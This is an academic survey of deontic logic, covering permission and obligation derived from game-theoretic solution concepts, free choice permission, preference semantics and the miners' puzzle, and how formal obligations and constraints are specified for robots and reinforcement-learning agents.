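In game theory, a solution concept is a rule that picks out the rational moves, or combinations of moves, in a game. Suppose Ann and Bob each run a coffee van and choose a place for the day without knowing the other's choice. In this invented table, the first number in each cell is Ann's profit and the second is Bob's.

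| | Bob: beach | Bob: park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: square** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Ann: park** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: station** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |

One move strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The square strictly dominates the station, because Ann gets 3 rather than 2 in both columns. Nothing strictly dominates the square or the park, so the rule "never play a strictly dominated move" leaves Ann with those two moves.

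Dong (2017), in *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, argued that a solution concept primarily gives permissions. Ann cannot go to both the square and the park, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false that she ought to go to each. She may go to either, and she ought to pick one.

Dong uses "rational recommendation" for all the permissions and obligations that come from a solution concept. Applying a second, stricter rule to the permitted moves gives a notion between permission and obligation. The square gives Ann at least as high a payoff as the park whatever Bob does, and a higher one if Bob goes to the park, so it is better by the weaker kind of dominance that Horty used. If an action is recommended when every way of doing it passes both rules, Ann's options are classified as follows.

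| Ann's action | Permitted | Recommended | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | yes | yes | no |
| Park | yes | no | no |
| Station | no | no | no |
| Square or park | yes | no | yes |

Ann may go to the park although the square is the better choice, the combination that standard deontic logic could not express. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) similarly defines an action as obligatory if it achieves a goal in a best way, and as permitted if it achieves the goal in a good way. If nobody has to pursue the goal, this kind of obligation is closer to Bradner's SHOULD than to MUST.

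Other solution concepts pick out combinations of moves. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing moves alone. If neither player chooses at random, the van game has two equilibria: Ann at the square with Bob at the park, and Ann at the park with Bob at the beach. The ties in the table are not the reason there is more than one. According to *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026), a two-player game can have several equilibria across whole ranges of payoffs.

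Permissions for a single player do not follow directly from equilibria. If Ann goes to the park because of one equilibrium and Bob goes there because of the other, both earn 1, the worst result in the table. Each move belongs to an equilibrium, but the pair is not one. By going to the park, Ann leaves the second equilibrium open but cannot bring it about. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) points out that work on deontic STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", does not discuss this difference between admitting an outcome and ensuring it.

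### Obligation as the weakest permission

Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015) developed a logic for this pattern in *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*. The logic's formulas stand for action types, such as "board the plane". An action type is a set of action tokens, which are particular ways of doing it, such as boarding by the front door or the back, early or late. The points of a model were worlds until now, but here they are the tokens available to the agent.

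Pφ means that every token of type φ is acceptable, so P is strong permission. One type is weaker than another if it is more general, as "board by either door" is weaker than "board by the front door". An action type is obligatory only if it is the weakest permitted type, meaning that every other permitted type is a special case of it. In the van game, the obligatory type is "square or park".

The main argument for the definition uses Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Suppose you ought to save the child, but something more general is permitted, such as "save the child or keep your shoes dry". Under strong permission, every way of doing this is acceptable, including walking past and keeping your shoes dry. Walking past violates the obligation, so nothing more general than saving the child can be permitted.

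The argument assumes that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which is demanding when permission is strong. If saving a child is obligatory, every way of saving the child would have to be acceptable, even one that sacrifices another child. Anglberger and colleagues accept this and make the obligatory action type more specific, so that the obligation is to save the child in a way that meets all the other requirements of morality.

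Besides propositional logic and the usual laws for □ and ◇, which here range over all the available tokens, the logic has these axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(φ ∨ ψ) → (Pφ ∧ Pψ) | If a choice is permitted, so is each option |
| Oφ → Pφ | Whatever is obligatory is permitted |
| Oφ → ◇φ | Whatever is obligatory is possible |
| Oφ → (Pψ → □(ψ → φ)) | Every permitted action is a way of doing what is obligatory |
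| □(φ ↔ ψ) → (Pφ ↔ Pψ), and the same for O | Types with the same tokens have the same status |

Anglberger and colleagues proved the axioms sound and complete for their models.

Obligation (O) and permission (P) are not duals in this logic. You have no duty to take off your shoes before wading in, but it does not follow that keeping them on is permitted, because one way of keeping them on is to walk away, which is not permitted.

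The axioms also allow only one obligation at a time. Suppose Oφ and Oψ are both true. By the second axiom, φ and ψ are both permitted. The fourth axiom then gives □(ψ → φ) and □(φ → ψ), so the two types have the same tokens. This blocks Ross's paradox about the nurse and the drug. But an internet standard may contain dozens of MUSTs, and the logic can express these only as a single obligation to satisfy them all. When a program breaks that obligation, the formula does not show which clause it broke.

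*Obligation as Weakest Permission* (2016) notes that the axioms do not make the weakest permission obligatory. They allow a game in which Ann may choose the square or the park but has no obligation to avoid the station. Anglberger and colleagues described a stronger logic in which the weakest permission is obligatory, and this logic is better for games.

The logic takes the solution concept as given, so an "obligatory" action is only as well justified as the rule that selects it. In one of Anglberger and colleagues' examples, smoking is evidence that a person has a gene for cancer. The person is better off smoking whether they lack the gene (4 against 2) or have it (0 against −1). Causal decision theory ignores what a choice is evidence of and considers only its effects, so it makes smoking obligatory. Someone who thinks the evidence should count could use the same logic to reach the opposite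 conclusion.

A solution concept may also yield recommendations that nobody can follow. Suppose Ann and Bob, now twins who tend to think alike, each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides differ. If she shows heads, Bob probably will too, so she ought to show tails. By the same reasoning, if she shows tails, she ought to show heads. Anglberger and colleagues represent this by letting the obligation vary with the token that Ann chooses. The axiom that "ought" implies "can" still holds, because the other side of the coin is always available. But whichever side Ann shows, she ought to have shown the other, so we can use the obligation to condemn her move afterwards but not to recommend one beforehand.

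### Minimal deontic logic

Johan van Benthem's minimal deontic logic of 1979 shares much of this approach but allows many obligations. It divides the tokens into acceptable and unacceptable ones. With N for "acceptable", it defines Oφ as □(N → φ) and Pφ as □(φ → N), the earlier formulas for obligation and strong permission. An obligation is a necessary condition for acting acceptably, and a permission is a sufficient one. The axiom linking them follows directly, because if every ψ-token is acceptable and every acceptable token is of type φ, then every ψ-token is of type φ.

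Dong compared the two logics in detail. These are the main differences:

| Principle | Minimal deontic logic | Weakest permission |
|---|---|---|
| Oφ → Pφ | no | yes |
| Oφ → ◇φ | no | yes |
| Oφ → O(φ ∨ ψ) | yes | no |
| (Pφ ∧ Pψ) → P(φ ∨ ψ) | yes | only if something is obligatory |

In minimal deontic logic, Ann has an obligation to go to "the square, the park or the station", because both of her acceptable moves are of that type. But she has no permission to do so, since one way of doing it is to go to the station, which is not acceptable. The action is obligatory but not permitted only in the sense that doing it is necessary but not sufficient for acting rationally. Ross's paradox also becomes less troubling, because the nurse's obligation to give the drug or throw it away does not imply permission to throw it away.

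One cannot remove the oddity by adding Oφ → Pφ to minimal deontic logic. The trivial type "do something or other" is always obligatory there, so it would also be permitted, and so would every action, since every action is a special case of it.

Minimal deontic logic suits a standard with many clauses, because an inspector can check each obligation separately. The weakest-permission logic suits a designer who wants to give an agent a single instruction that covers everything and leaves open every acceptable way of carrying it out.

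### Actions as terms: Segerberg's logic

In both logics, P and O apply to formulas, so they can be nested, as in OPφ. If formulas stand for action types, then Pφ must also be an action type, but it is hard to see how anyone could perform it.

Krister Segerberg's deontic action logic of 1982 rules out such formulas by keeping action terms and formulas apart. It does this through its grammar, whereas the cancer logic separates properties from actions by how they relate to intervals of time. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) presents Segerberg's language in modern notation. The term α ⊔ β names a choice between two actions, α ⊓ β names doing both at once, and ᾱ names anything other than α. Applying P (permitted) or F (forbidden) to a term produces a formula. For example, F(driving ⊓ drinking) means that drinking while driving is forbidden. P(F(driving)) is not a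 formula, because F(driving) does not name an action.

A model has a set of tokens with two subsets, the permitted and the forbidden, which do not overlap. P(α) is true if all tokens of α are permitted, and F(α) if all are forbidden. The deontic axioms are:

- P(α ⊔ β) ↔ (P(α) ∧ P(β))
- F(α ⊔ β) ↔ (F(α) ∧ F(β))
- (P(α) ∧ F(α)) ↔ (α = 0), where 0 is the impossible action.

Driving is neither permitted nor forbidden if drivers may drive sober but not drunk. A token can also lie outside both the permitted and the forbidden subsets, so a model can represent an action on which nobody has ruled, such as taking a painkiller at night.

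Dong asked how much separating terms from formulas changes the logic. Dong translated Robert Trypuz and Piotr Kulicki's version, which has the same three deontic axioms, into minimal deontic logic, with P(α) becoming Pφ and F(α) becoming O¬φ. Formulas of minimal deontic logic translate back if they contain no nested deontic operators and no action types outside an operator. Dong concluded that the main difference between the two logics is that minimal deontic logic allows deontic operators to be nested.

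But the proof of the first translation has a gap. Minimal deontic logic forbids every token that is not acceptable. If no rule covers giving the painkiller, F(give) is false in the action logic, but its translation, O¬give, is true in Dong's model. One can repair the construction by replacing each uncovered token with two copies, one acceptable and one not. Both P(give) and F(give) then translate into false formulas, as they should. The repair shows that neither language can distinguish an action that no rule covers from one that the rules allow in some forms and forbid in others. An operator for authorisation would have to make that distinction.

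*Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (Castro and Maibaum, 2014) uses a richer language to reason about programs that have to recover from faults. The language includes propositions about states, formulas of the form [α]φ for the results of actions, and both weak and strong permission. The paper shows that an automatic prover for this language needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Most dynamic logics with similar operations on actions belong to a class that is thought to be harder.

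In this language, α is obligatory if every way of doing α is permitted and no way of doing anything else is, so α is again the weakest permission. But Dong found only a partial match with the logic of Anglberger and colleagues. Some formulas about results and weak permission translate in only one direction, and the translation of obligation assumes that something is obligatory.

Areces and colleagues replaced Segerberg's sets of tokens with two Boolean algebras, one for actions and one for formulas. Two mappings from actions to formulas represent permission and prohibition. A designer can change either algebra without rebuilding the rest. If the formulas form a Heyting algebra, for instance, "φ or not φ" is no longer always true. This suits a legal system that accepts certain statements only on evidence, where neither "the driver was drunk" nor its negation may have been established. Areces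 and colleagues proved completeness for each variation.

### Tea or coffee

"You may take tea or coffee" normally leaves the choice to the guest. The principle behind this inference is free choice permission:

P(t ∨ c) → (Pt ∧ Pc)

In standard deontic logic, Pc does not follow from P(t ∨ c). If the guest takes tea in some ideal worlds and coffee in none, P(t ∨ c) is true and Pc is false.

Adding the principle as an axiom makes things worse. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, set out the problem in four steps:

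| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t → (t ∨ c) | Propositional logic |
| 2 | Pt → P(t ∨ c) | Step 1, since whatever follows from something permitted is permitted |
| 3 | Pt → (Pt ∧ Pc) | Step 2 and free choice |
| 4 | Pt → Pc | Step 3 |

The derivation works whatever c means, so a guest who may take tea may also take the silver. If anything is permitted, then everything is, so nothing can be prohibited.

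Strong permission avoids this result because step 2 fails. Even if every way of taking tea is acceptable, some ways of "taking tea or the silver" are not. Free choice still holds, since a strong permission to take tea or coffee covers both.

Some permissions containing "or" do not offer a choice. Dong gives the example "Detectives may go by bus or boat – but I forget which." The speaker is reporting that at least one of the two is allowed, so a detective who took the boat because of this sentence might break a rule. Anyone who translates written rules into logic therefore has to decide, for each such sentence, whether it offers a choice.

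### The vegetarian's free lunch

Strong permission extends to every special case of what is permitted, which causes trouble when a special case adds an unwanted condition. Suppose you may order a vegetarian lunch. Ordering it is equivalent to "ordering it and paying, or ordering it and not paying", so by free choice you may order it and not pay. Dong attributes this example to Sven Ove Hansson and adds one about a patient with stomach trouble, whose permission to eat one cookie becomes a permission to eat several.

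Anglberger and colleagues keep free choice and attribute the problem to an incomplete description of the permitted action. In their view, the restaurant permitted ordering lunch *and paying for it*, and every way of doing that is acceptable. When an unforeseen exception turns up, the authority should refine the permission.

This works well for games because Ann's table lists every move that matters, so no special case of "go to the square" can introduce a harm that the solution concept leaves out. A restaurant has no such list, so it would have to rule out not paying, stealing the cutlery and everything else a diner might do wrong, much as Anderson's definition of safety required a complete account of what John does while he drinks his water.

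Governatori and Rotolo restrict the inference instead. Their operator Ps stands for explicit permission by some norm, which is closer to authorisation than to the strong permission discussed so far, and Pw stands for weak permission. They propose two guarded axioms:

- (Ps(φ ∨ ψ) ∧ O¬φ) → Psψ: if one option is forbidden, the permission passes to the other.
- (Ps(φ ∨ ψ) ∧ Pwφ ∧ Pwψ) → (Psφ ∧ Psψ): if neither option is forbidden, both are explicitly permitted.

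In one example, a shop lets online customers either exchange clothes that do not fit or keep them and receive a refund of 10. A customer who chooses one option loses the right to the other. A customer who has permission to exchange and does so must return the original packaging. Unrestricted free choice leads to a contradiction, because a customer who exchanges would be both permitted and forbidden to take the refund. Without any free choice principle, one could not derive the permission to exchange, so the duty to return the packaging would never arise. Under the first guarded axiom, choosing the exchange forbids the refund, the permission then applies to the exchange, and the customer must return the packaging.

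The guarded axioms also give the right result in the lunch example. Ordering without paying is forbidden, so permission to order implies permission to order and pay. But the axioms make explicit permission easier to obtain than its name suggests. If no rule forbids humming over lunch or staying silent, then by the second axiom permission to order lunch implies explicit permission to order lunch and hum, even though no norm mentions humming. This is harmless for humming, but a software agent would be authorised to perform any unregulated act that was a way of doing something already allowed.

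Dong's own remedy changes the logic of actions so that "order lunch" no longer automatically splits into ordering and paying, and ordering without paying. This weaker logic also blocks harmless inferences. To recover some of them, Dong adds a principle from non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

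## Obligations derived from preferences: the miners' puzzle, robots and learning agents

In the coffee-van game, the payoffs determined where Ann might go. A preference ordering can play a similar role in any situation where someone has ranked the possible worlds. The cancer logic's [PREF] only compares two actions, whereas preference semantics derives obligations from the ranking. As before, O(ψ/φ) requires ψ to hold in all the best worlds where φ is true. The matching permission, P(ψ/φ), is true if ψ holds in at least one of them. Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson introduced this approach in 1968 and 1969, and *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) surveys the systems that grew out of it.

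### Duties that arise when another is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone violates another obligation. Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. In it, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Let h mean that he goes and t that he tells them.

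| Sentence | Standard deontic logic | Preference semantics |
|---|---|---|
| He ought to go | Oh | Oh |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them | O(h → t) | O(t/h) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | ¬h → O¬t | O(¬t/¬h) |
| He does not go | ¬h | ¬h |

In standard deontic logic, the first two formulas imply Ot and the last two imply O¬t, and the axiom Oφ → ¬O¬φ rules out having both. Writing the third sentence as O(¬h → ¬t) avoids the contradiction but makes the sentence redundant, because it already follows from Oh. The formula Oh also implies O(¬h → t), which would require him to announce a visit he is not going to make.

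Parent's model ranks four worlds. In the best one the man goes (h) and tells his neighbours that he is coming (t), and in the worst he tells them but stays at home. The other two, where he goes unannounced or stays at home and keeps quiet, lie in between. The best world contains h, the best world with h contains t, and the best world without h lacks t, so all three obligations are true together. A division into ideal and non-ideal worlds could not make all three true, because it would not rank the two worlds where he stays at home.

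The drawback is that one can no longer infer O¬t from O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h, yet the man at home wants to know what he ought to do now. In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier suggested putting all the known facts into the condition, so that an agent's actual duties are whatever holds in the best worlds compatible with those facts.

This works until an irrelevant fact is added. If it is raining, the condition becomes "he does not go and it is raining", and Chisholm's sentences do not guarantee that rainy worlds are ranked like dry ones. Boutilier borrowed a remedy from Judea Pearl's System Z, a method of default reasoning that ranks every world as high as the stated obligations allow. Rain violates no obligation, so rainy worlds rank as high as dry ones and the man still ought to keep quiet.

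"Best" is ambiguous when some worlds cannot be compared. Parent calls a world optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is strictly better. If there are only two worlds and they are incomparable, neither is optimal, so "ψ holds in every optimal world" is vacuously true and everything is obligatory. Both worlds are maximal, however, so if "best" means maximal, only what holds in both is obligatory.

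### Ten miners and two shafts

A ranking of worlds can mislead an agent that does not know which world it is in. Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) discusses a puzzle from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

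| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers plainly ought to block neither. But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in A or B, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B.

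If we rank worlds by the number of lives saved, the best worlds are the two in which the rescuers block the right shaft. Both conditional obligations are then true, but so is "the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts". This is Horty's gambling problem again, and his comparison by dominance does not settle it, because none of the three actions dominates another.

Boutilier had noticed the difficulty in an example about umbrellas. The best outcome is a dry day without an umbrella, so an agent that aims at the best world leaves its umbrella at home, even if it has no idea whether it will rain. He described a cautious alternative, which compares the worst outcome of each action. The cautious agent takes its umbrella, and cautious rescuers block neither shaft. But they would still block neither if that saved only one miner, even though blocking either shaft would save five on average.

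What an agent ought to do depends on how much worse the bad outcome is, not just on how the outcomes are ranked and how likely they are. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver at a blind country crossroads, where there is almost certainly no car coming. The driver ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the ranking and the probabilities could be the same, but the advice would change.

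A second question is whose information determines what someone ought to do. Suppose an adviser who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" depended only on what the rescuers know, the adviser would be wrong. If it depended on all the facts, the rescuers could never conclude that they ought to block neither, since they know that one of the other actions would save more lives. If "ought" had a different sense for each party, the adviser would not be disagreeing with the rescuers.

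Kolodny and MacFarlane kept all the premises but denied that modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p, then q" and p to q, is generally valid for such conditionals. They argued that most everyday uses of the rule remain acceptable. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, replied that letting the meaning of "ought" vary with context solves the puzzle more satisfactorily. Carr, in *The If P, Ought P Problem*, argued that information affects "ought" in two ways that can vary independently, whereas Kolodny and MacFarlane's semantics ties them together.

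### Deontic Action Model Logic

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, put the averages into the logic itself. Deontic Action Model Logic begins with a Kripke model of what an agent knows and assigns each world a number for its desirability. A second structure, the action model, lists the actions available at a decision point and gives each a precondition. For the miners, the derivation runs as follows:

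1. There are six worlds. The miners are in A or B, and ten, nine or none of them survive. The number of survivors is the world's desirability, and the rescuer cannot tell the six worlds apart.
2. Each action keeps only the worlds that fit its precondition. Blocking A keeps "in A, ten survive" and "in B, none survive". Blocking B keeps the reverse pair, and blocking neither keeps the two worlds with nine survivors.
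3. The average desirability of the worlds kept is 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither.
4. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average, so the rescuer ought to block neither.

The logic accounts for likelihood only by averaging over the worlds an agent considers possible, treating them all as equally likely. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. These would matter because a rescuer who is 95 per cent sure that the miners are in A would save 9.5 miners on average by blocking A. A modeller can imitate this probability by including nineteen copies of each A-world for every B-world.

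Obligations in this logic have the form O(α|φ), where α is an action term, and are true if α has the highest average and φ is true after α. Unlike the condition in O(ψ/φ), this φ does not restrict which worlds go into the average. "The rescuer ought to block A, given that the miners are in A" is therefore false even when they are in A. If the rescuer *learns* that they are in A, the averages change to 10, 0 and 9, and blocking A becomes obligatory. The logic replaces "if the miners are in A" with "if we know that the miners are in A". Kolodny and MacFarlane thought this replacement a significant loss, because the original conditionals seem true to anyone who deliberates about the case.

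Cignarale's second example is about sharing information. Alice must choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works in 40 per cent of cases, whether or not the patient has the allergy. Bethany knows that the patient has it, but Alice does not know this. The first drug has an average value of 50 given what Alice knows, so she ought to give it. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, that value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second drug.

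Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to inform Alice, on the condition that Alice, once she knows of the allergy, ought to give the second drug. The result depends entirely on this condition, because Bethany's own worlds have the values 0 and 40 whether or not she speaks, so both of her options average 20. Without the condition, the definition makes speaking and staying silent equally obligatory, because it does not use Alice's likely response to evaluate Bethany's choice.

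The main theorem is that the logic is sound and complete. Cignarale proves completeness by translating every formula that contains O into one that does not. If e stands for "α has the highest average", then O(α|p) becomes "the precondition of α is met, and p, and e". The logic without O was already known to be complete.

One of the axioms behind the translation wrongly omits e. It makes O(α|¬φ) equivalent to "the precondition of α is met, and not O(α|φ)". If α is blocking A and φ is a contradiction, the right-hand side is true wherever the rescuer can block A, so the axiom implies a duty to block A, which does not hold in the semantics. Adding e to the right-hand side prevents this, and the translation needs the same addition.

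### A robot at the traffic light

The number of lives saved is a natural scale for a ranking, but most designers have no such numbers. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, a paper for the 2025 PRIMA conference on multi-agent systems, Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues computed the ranking from a list of what a designer has expressly allowed.

Each state in their models consists of a permission base, which is a finite list of allowed formulas, and a valuation. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed formula that the other satisfies. A formula is explicitly permitted only if it is on the list, so being logically equivalent to a listed formula is not enough. It is implicitly permitted under a condition if it holds in at least one of the best states that meet the condition. Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that every explicitly permitted formula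 is also implicitly permitted under any condition compatible with it.

In their case study, a mobile robot comes to a junction where the light is red, green or flashing orange. The designer has listed two allowances:

- green → cross
- ((green ∨ orange) ∧ ¬vehicle) → cross, where "vehicle" means that another vehicle is approaching from the right.

They also assumed that the light shows one colour at a time and that the robot can cross when the light is green and no vehicle is approaching from the right.

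| What the robot knows | Does permission to cross follow? |
|---|---|
| The light is red | no |
| The light is green | yes |
| The light is flashing orange | no |
| The light is not red and no vehicle is approaching from the right | yes |

Permission to cross does not follow from flashing orange alone because a vehicle may be approaching. It does not follow from red either, but only because the assumptions leave open that crossing on red is impossible or that the list has further entries that favour waiting. At a red light neither allowance's condition is met, so both allowances are true whatever the robot does. If the list contains nothing else and the robot is physically able to cross on red, crossing is as good as waiting, and the robot has an implicit permission to cross.

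Ciabattoni and colleagues intend the robot to act only on permissions it can derive, and under that policy it stays put. A designer who worries that someone will later add "the robot can cross on red" and declare the list complete should also add "red → ¬cross".

An act is prohibited under a condition if the robot can derive permission to refrain from it but not permission to do it. An act is obligatory if refraining from it is prohibited. Prohibitions and obligations are both defeasible, since a new allowance can cancel them. An act that is not prohibited is tacitly permitted, which is close to weak permission. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not rely on tacit permission alone.

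They tested these definitions on a puzzle about table manners. You should not eat with your fingers, but you should if you are eating asparagus. In older preference logics, these two rules together imply that you should not eat asparagus. If "no fingers" and "asparagus → fingers" are treated as allowances, eating with your fingers is prohibited in general but obligatory for asparagus, and eating asparagus remains allowed. Adding "fingers → wash them" gives the contrary-to-duty obligation to wash your fingers if you have used them.

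If every state has the same list, deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Without the operator for explicit allowances, the problem is in a class thought to be easier. The operator adds difficulty because, with it, a short formula can require exponentially many states.

However, a chain of ever better states never has to be longer than the number of conditional permissions in the formula plus one. The decision procedure uses this limit to turn the question into a quantified Boolean formula, a statement about truth values that uses "for all" and "for some". The first part of the new formula encodes a guess about which allowances and conditional permissions are true, and the rest encodes a level-by-level check that the states they require can exist. Existing solvers can then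 evaluate it.

### Learning agents with a mission and a constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which specifies states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. A policy assigns an action to every state.

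Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state a learning agent's obligations in Expected Act Utilitarianism, a version of Horty's utilitarian STIT logic. Each history has a value, and an agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal action guarantees φ. This logic compares actions by expected value, whereas Horty compared them by dominance. By expected value, the rescuers' only optimal action is to block neither shaft, so they ought to see to it that nine miners survive. Because a learning agent follows its policy indefinitely, a strategic version of the "ought" operator is defined by what every optimal policy guarantees.

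The φ in such an obligation can set a limit on a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.75, the agent never enters the playground". This suits agents in uncertain environments, where there may be no policy that rules out an event completely.

In an experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a simulated drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The drone earns 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 anywhere else. The best policy for these rewards has an expected utility of 142 but almost always takes the drone over a playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjusted the policy to raise the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it was below 0.75, and to raise utility otherwise. The drone then avoided the playground with a probability near 0.75 and had a utility of almost 120. When they pursued both aims at every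 step, the drone almost always avoided the playground, but its utility fell below 110.

They also wrote a program to check whether an agent has a given strategic obligation. It finds the optimal policy, deletes all other actions and tests whether φ holds in what remains. On a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, this took about 25 seconds.

The two halves of this work fit together awkwardly, because if duties are what the optimal policy guarantees, a drone whose optimal policy flies over the playground has no duty to avoid it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) resolves this by distinguishing the explicit reward, which encodes the mission, from an implicit "deontic" reward. An agent meets its obligations by acting optimally for the deontic reward, so it should choose, among the policies that are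 best for that reward, the one that is best for the mission. The designer states the constraint directly as a formula, so nobody has to write down the deontic reward.

The task is then to find the policy with the highest mission utility among those that satisfy the constraint. Makarova and Abbas mainly treat constraints of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ until Ψ", such as "avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". Ordinary policy improvement goes through the states and switches to whichever action has the highest expected utility. Their version starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and restricts the choice at each state:

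1. Compute x, the probability of fulfilling "Φ until Ψ" from each state under the current policy.
2. For each available action, average the x-values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Keep the actions whose average is at least λ. If "Φ until Ψ" can no longer come true from this state, keep them all.
4. Among the actions kept, pick the one with the highest expected utility, and switch to it if that improves on the current policy.

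Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that no change at a single state would raise utility without violating the constraint. They show that every switch preserves the constraint and raises utility, and since there are finitely many policies, the process must stop.

The first part of the proof has a gap, because step 3 tests the probability from the current state, while the constraint concerns the probability from the start. Suppose λ is 0.5. A robot reaches a junction with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks down. From the junction, a quiet road always leads to the goal, and a higher-reward road leads there half the time. Under the initial policy, the robot takes the quiet road and reaches the goal with probability 0.6. At the junction, the higher-reward road has a success probability of exactly 0.5, which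 passes the test, so the robot switches to it. Its probability of success from the start is now 0.3, which is below λ. Recomputing that probability before accepting each switch would close the gap, and the rest of the proof would then hold.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two models small enough that they could find the best policy by trying every one. On a four-state model, the algorithm found the best policy, which had a value of 71.05. On a six-state model of a robot in a grid, it stopped at a value of 26.03 when 78.71 was possible, so local optimality can be a weak guarantee.

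Sometimes picking a random action from those it had kept helped the algorithm escape. For the constraint "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal", the algorithm reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs with its best setting. These tests cover only toy problems, so they don't show whether the method would work for a robot with thousands of states.

### Is everything but the best forbidden?

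If agents ought to do whatever every optimal action guarantees, they violate a duty each time they choose the second-best action. Suppose a drone has two routes, with expected utilities of 120 and 119. If the first is the only optimal action, the drone ought to take it, and taking the second is as much a violation as crashing. The theory has no category for acts that are recommended but not required, or for generosity that goes beyond duty.

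One reply is that there are often several best options. In Ciabattoni and colleagues' models, two states that satisfy different allowances can be incomparable, and the agent may then choose either. Ties have the same effect in Expected Act Utilitarianism, where the agent ought to do only what all the optimal actions guarantee, much as Ann ought to choose the square or the park. Cignarale's logic handles ties less well, because it makes each tied action obligatory although the agent can perform only one. Exact ties are rare when values are finely graded numbers, so this reply helps mainly when some options are incomparable.

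Separating the mission from the constraint works better. Every policy that satisfies the constraint is then permissible, and the permissible policy with the highest mission utility is recommended. The constraint corresponds to Bradner's MUST. A drone that avoids the playground with probability 0.75 meets its obligation, and one that avoids it with probability 0.95 does more than is required.

This answer gives up part of the original idea, though, because the deontic reward must assign the same value to all compliant policies to leave them permissible, so it only restates the constraint. Makarova and Abbas see a related circularity. It may be impossible to express some constraints as a sum of rewards for single steps. One would then need a rule for assigning values to whole histories, and the natural rule is the formula that the values were supposed to explain. They also point out that a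 STIT logic of obligation without utilities already exists. Deriving obligations from utilities adds little for a designer who starts with a written norm. It is more useful in cases like the miners', where no rule covers the situation and the duty has to be derived from the stakes.

### Whose preferences count?

A preference logic works with any ranking, whoever supplies it. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu say that moral reasoning may involve the preferences of the acting agent and also those of authorities such as lawgivers or one's conscience. Boutilier allows an agent's "obligations" to be simply the goals its designer has set. Cignarale assumes that all agents agree on how desirable each world is, which is reasonable when miners' lives are at stake but not in most disputes.

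The patients at the hospital want the drone to deliver quickly, while parents near the playground want it to stay away. A threshold of 0.75 lets it fly over the children on up to a quarter of its trips. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that stakeholders are willing to accept, but the patients and the parents are unlikely to accept the same level of risk.

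One could count a world as better only if everyone affected agrees that it is. The fast route and the detour would then be incomparable, and the drone would be permitted to take either. Nobody's preference would override anyone else's, but the parents would lose the protection they wanted.

A more practical response is to state the reasons for the ranking. Van Benthem and Liu distinguish a ranking that is given from one that is derived from reasons, which they represent as a graph of priorities. Critics can then dispute a particular reason or its place in the order. The robot's list of allowances and an explicit obligation to avoid the playground have the same advantage. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer such an obligation to adjusting the reward because it makes the trade-off easier to see. However, if the hospital and the city each wrote a list for the drone, the semantics could rank worlds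 by either list but could not determine which of them had the right to issue one.

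## Authorisation in open agent systems: power, permission and obligation

The right to issue a list of allowances for a drone is an example of institutional power, the recognised capacity to create or change rights and duties by a designated act. The logics described so far cannot represent this kind of power.

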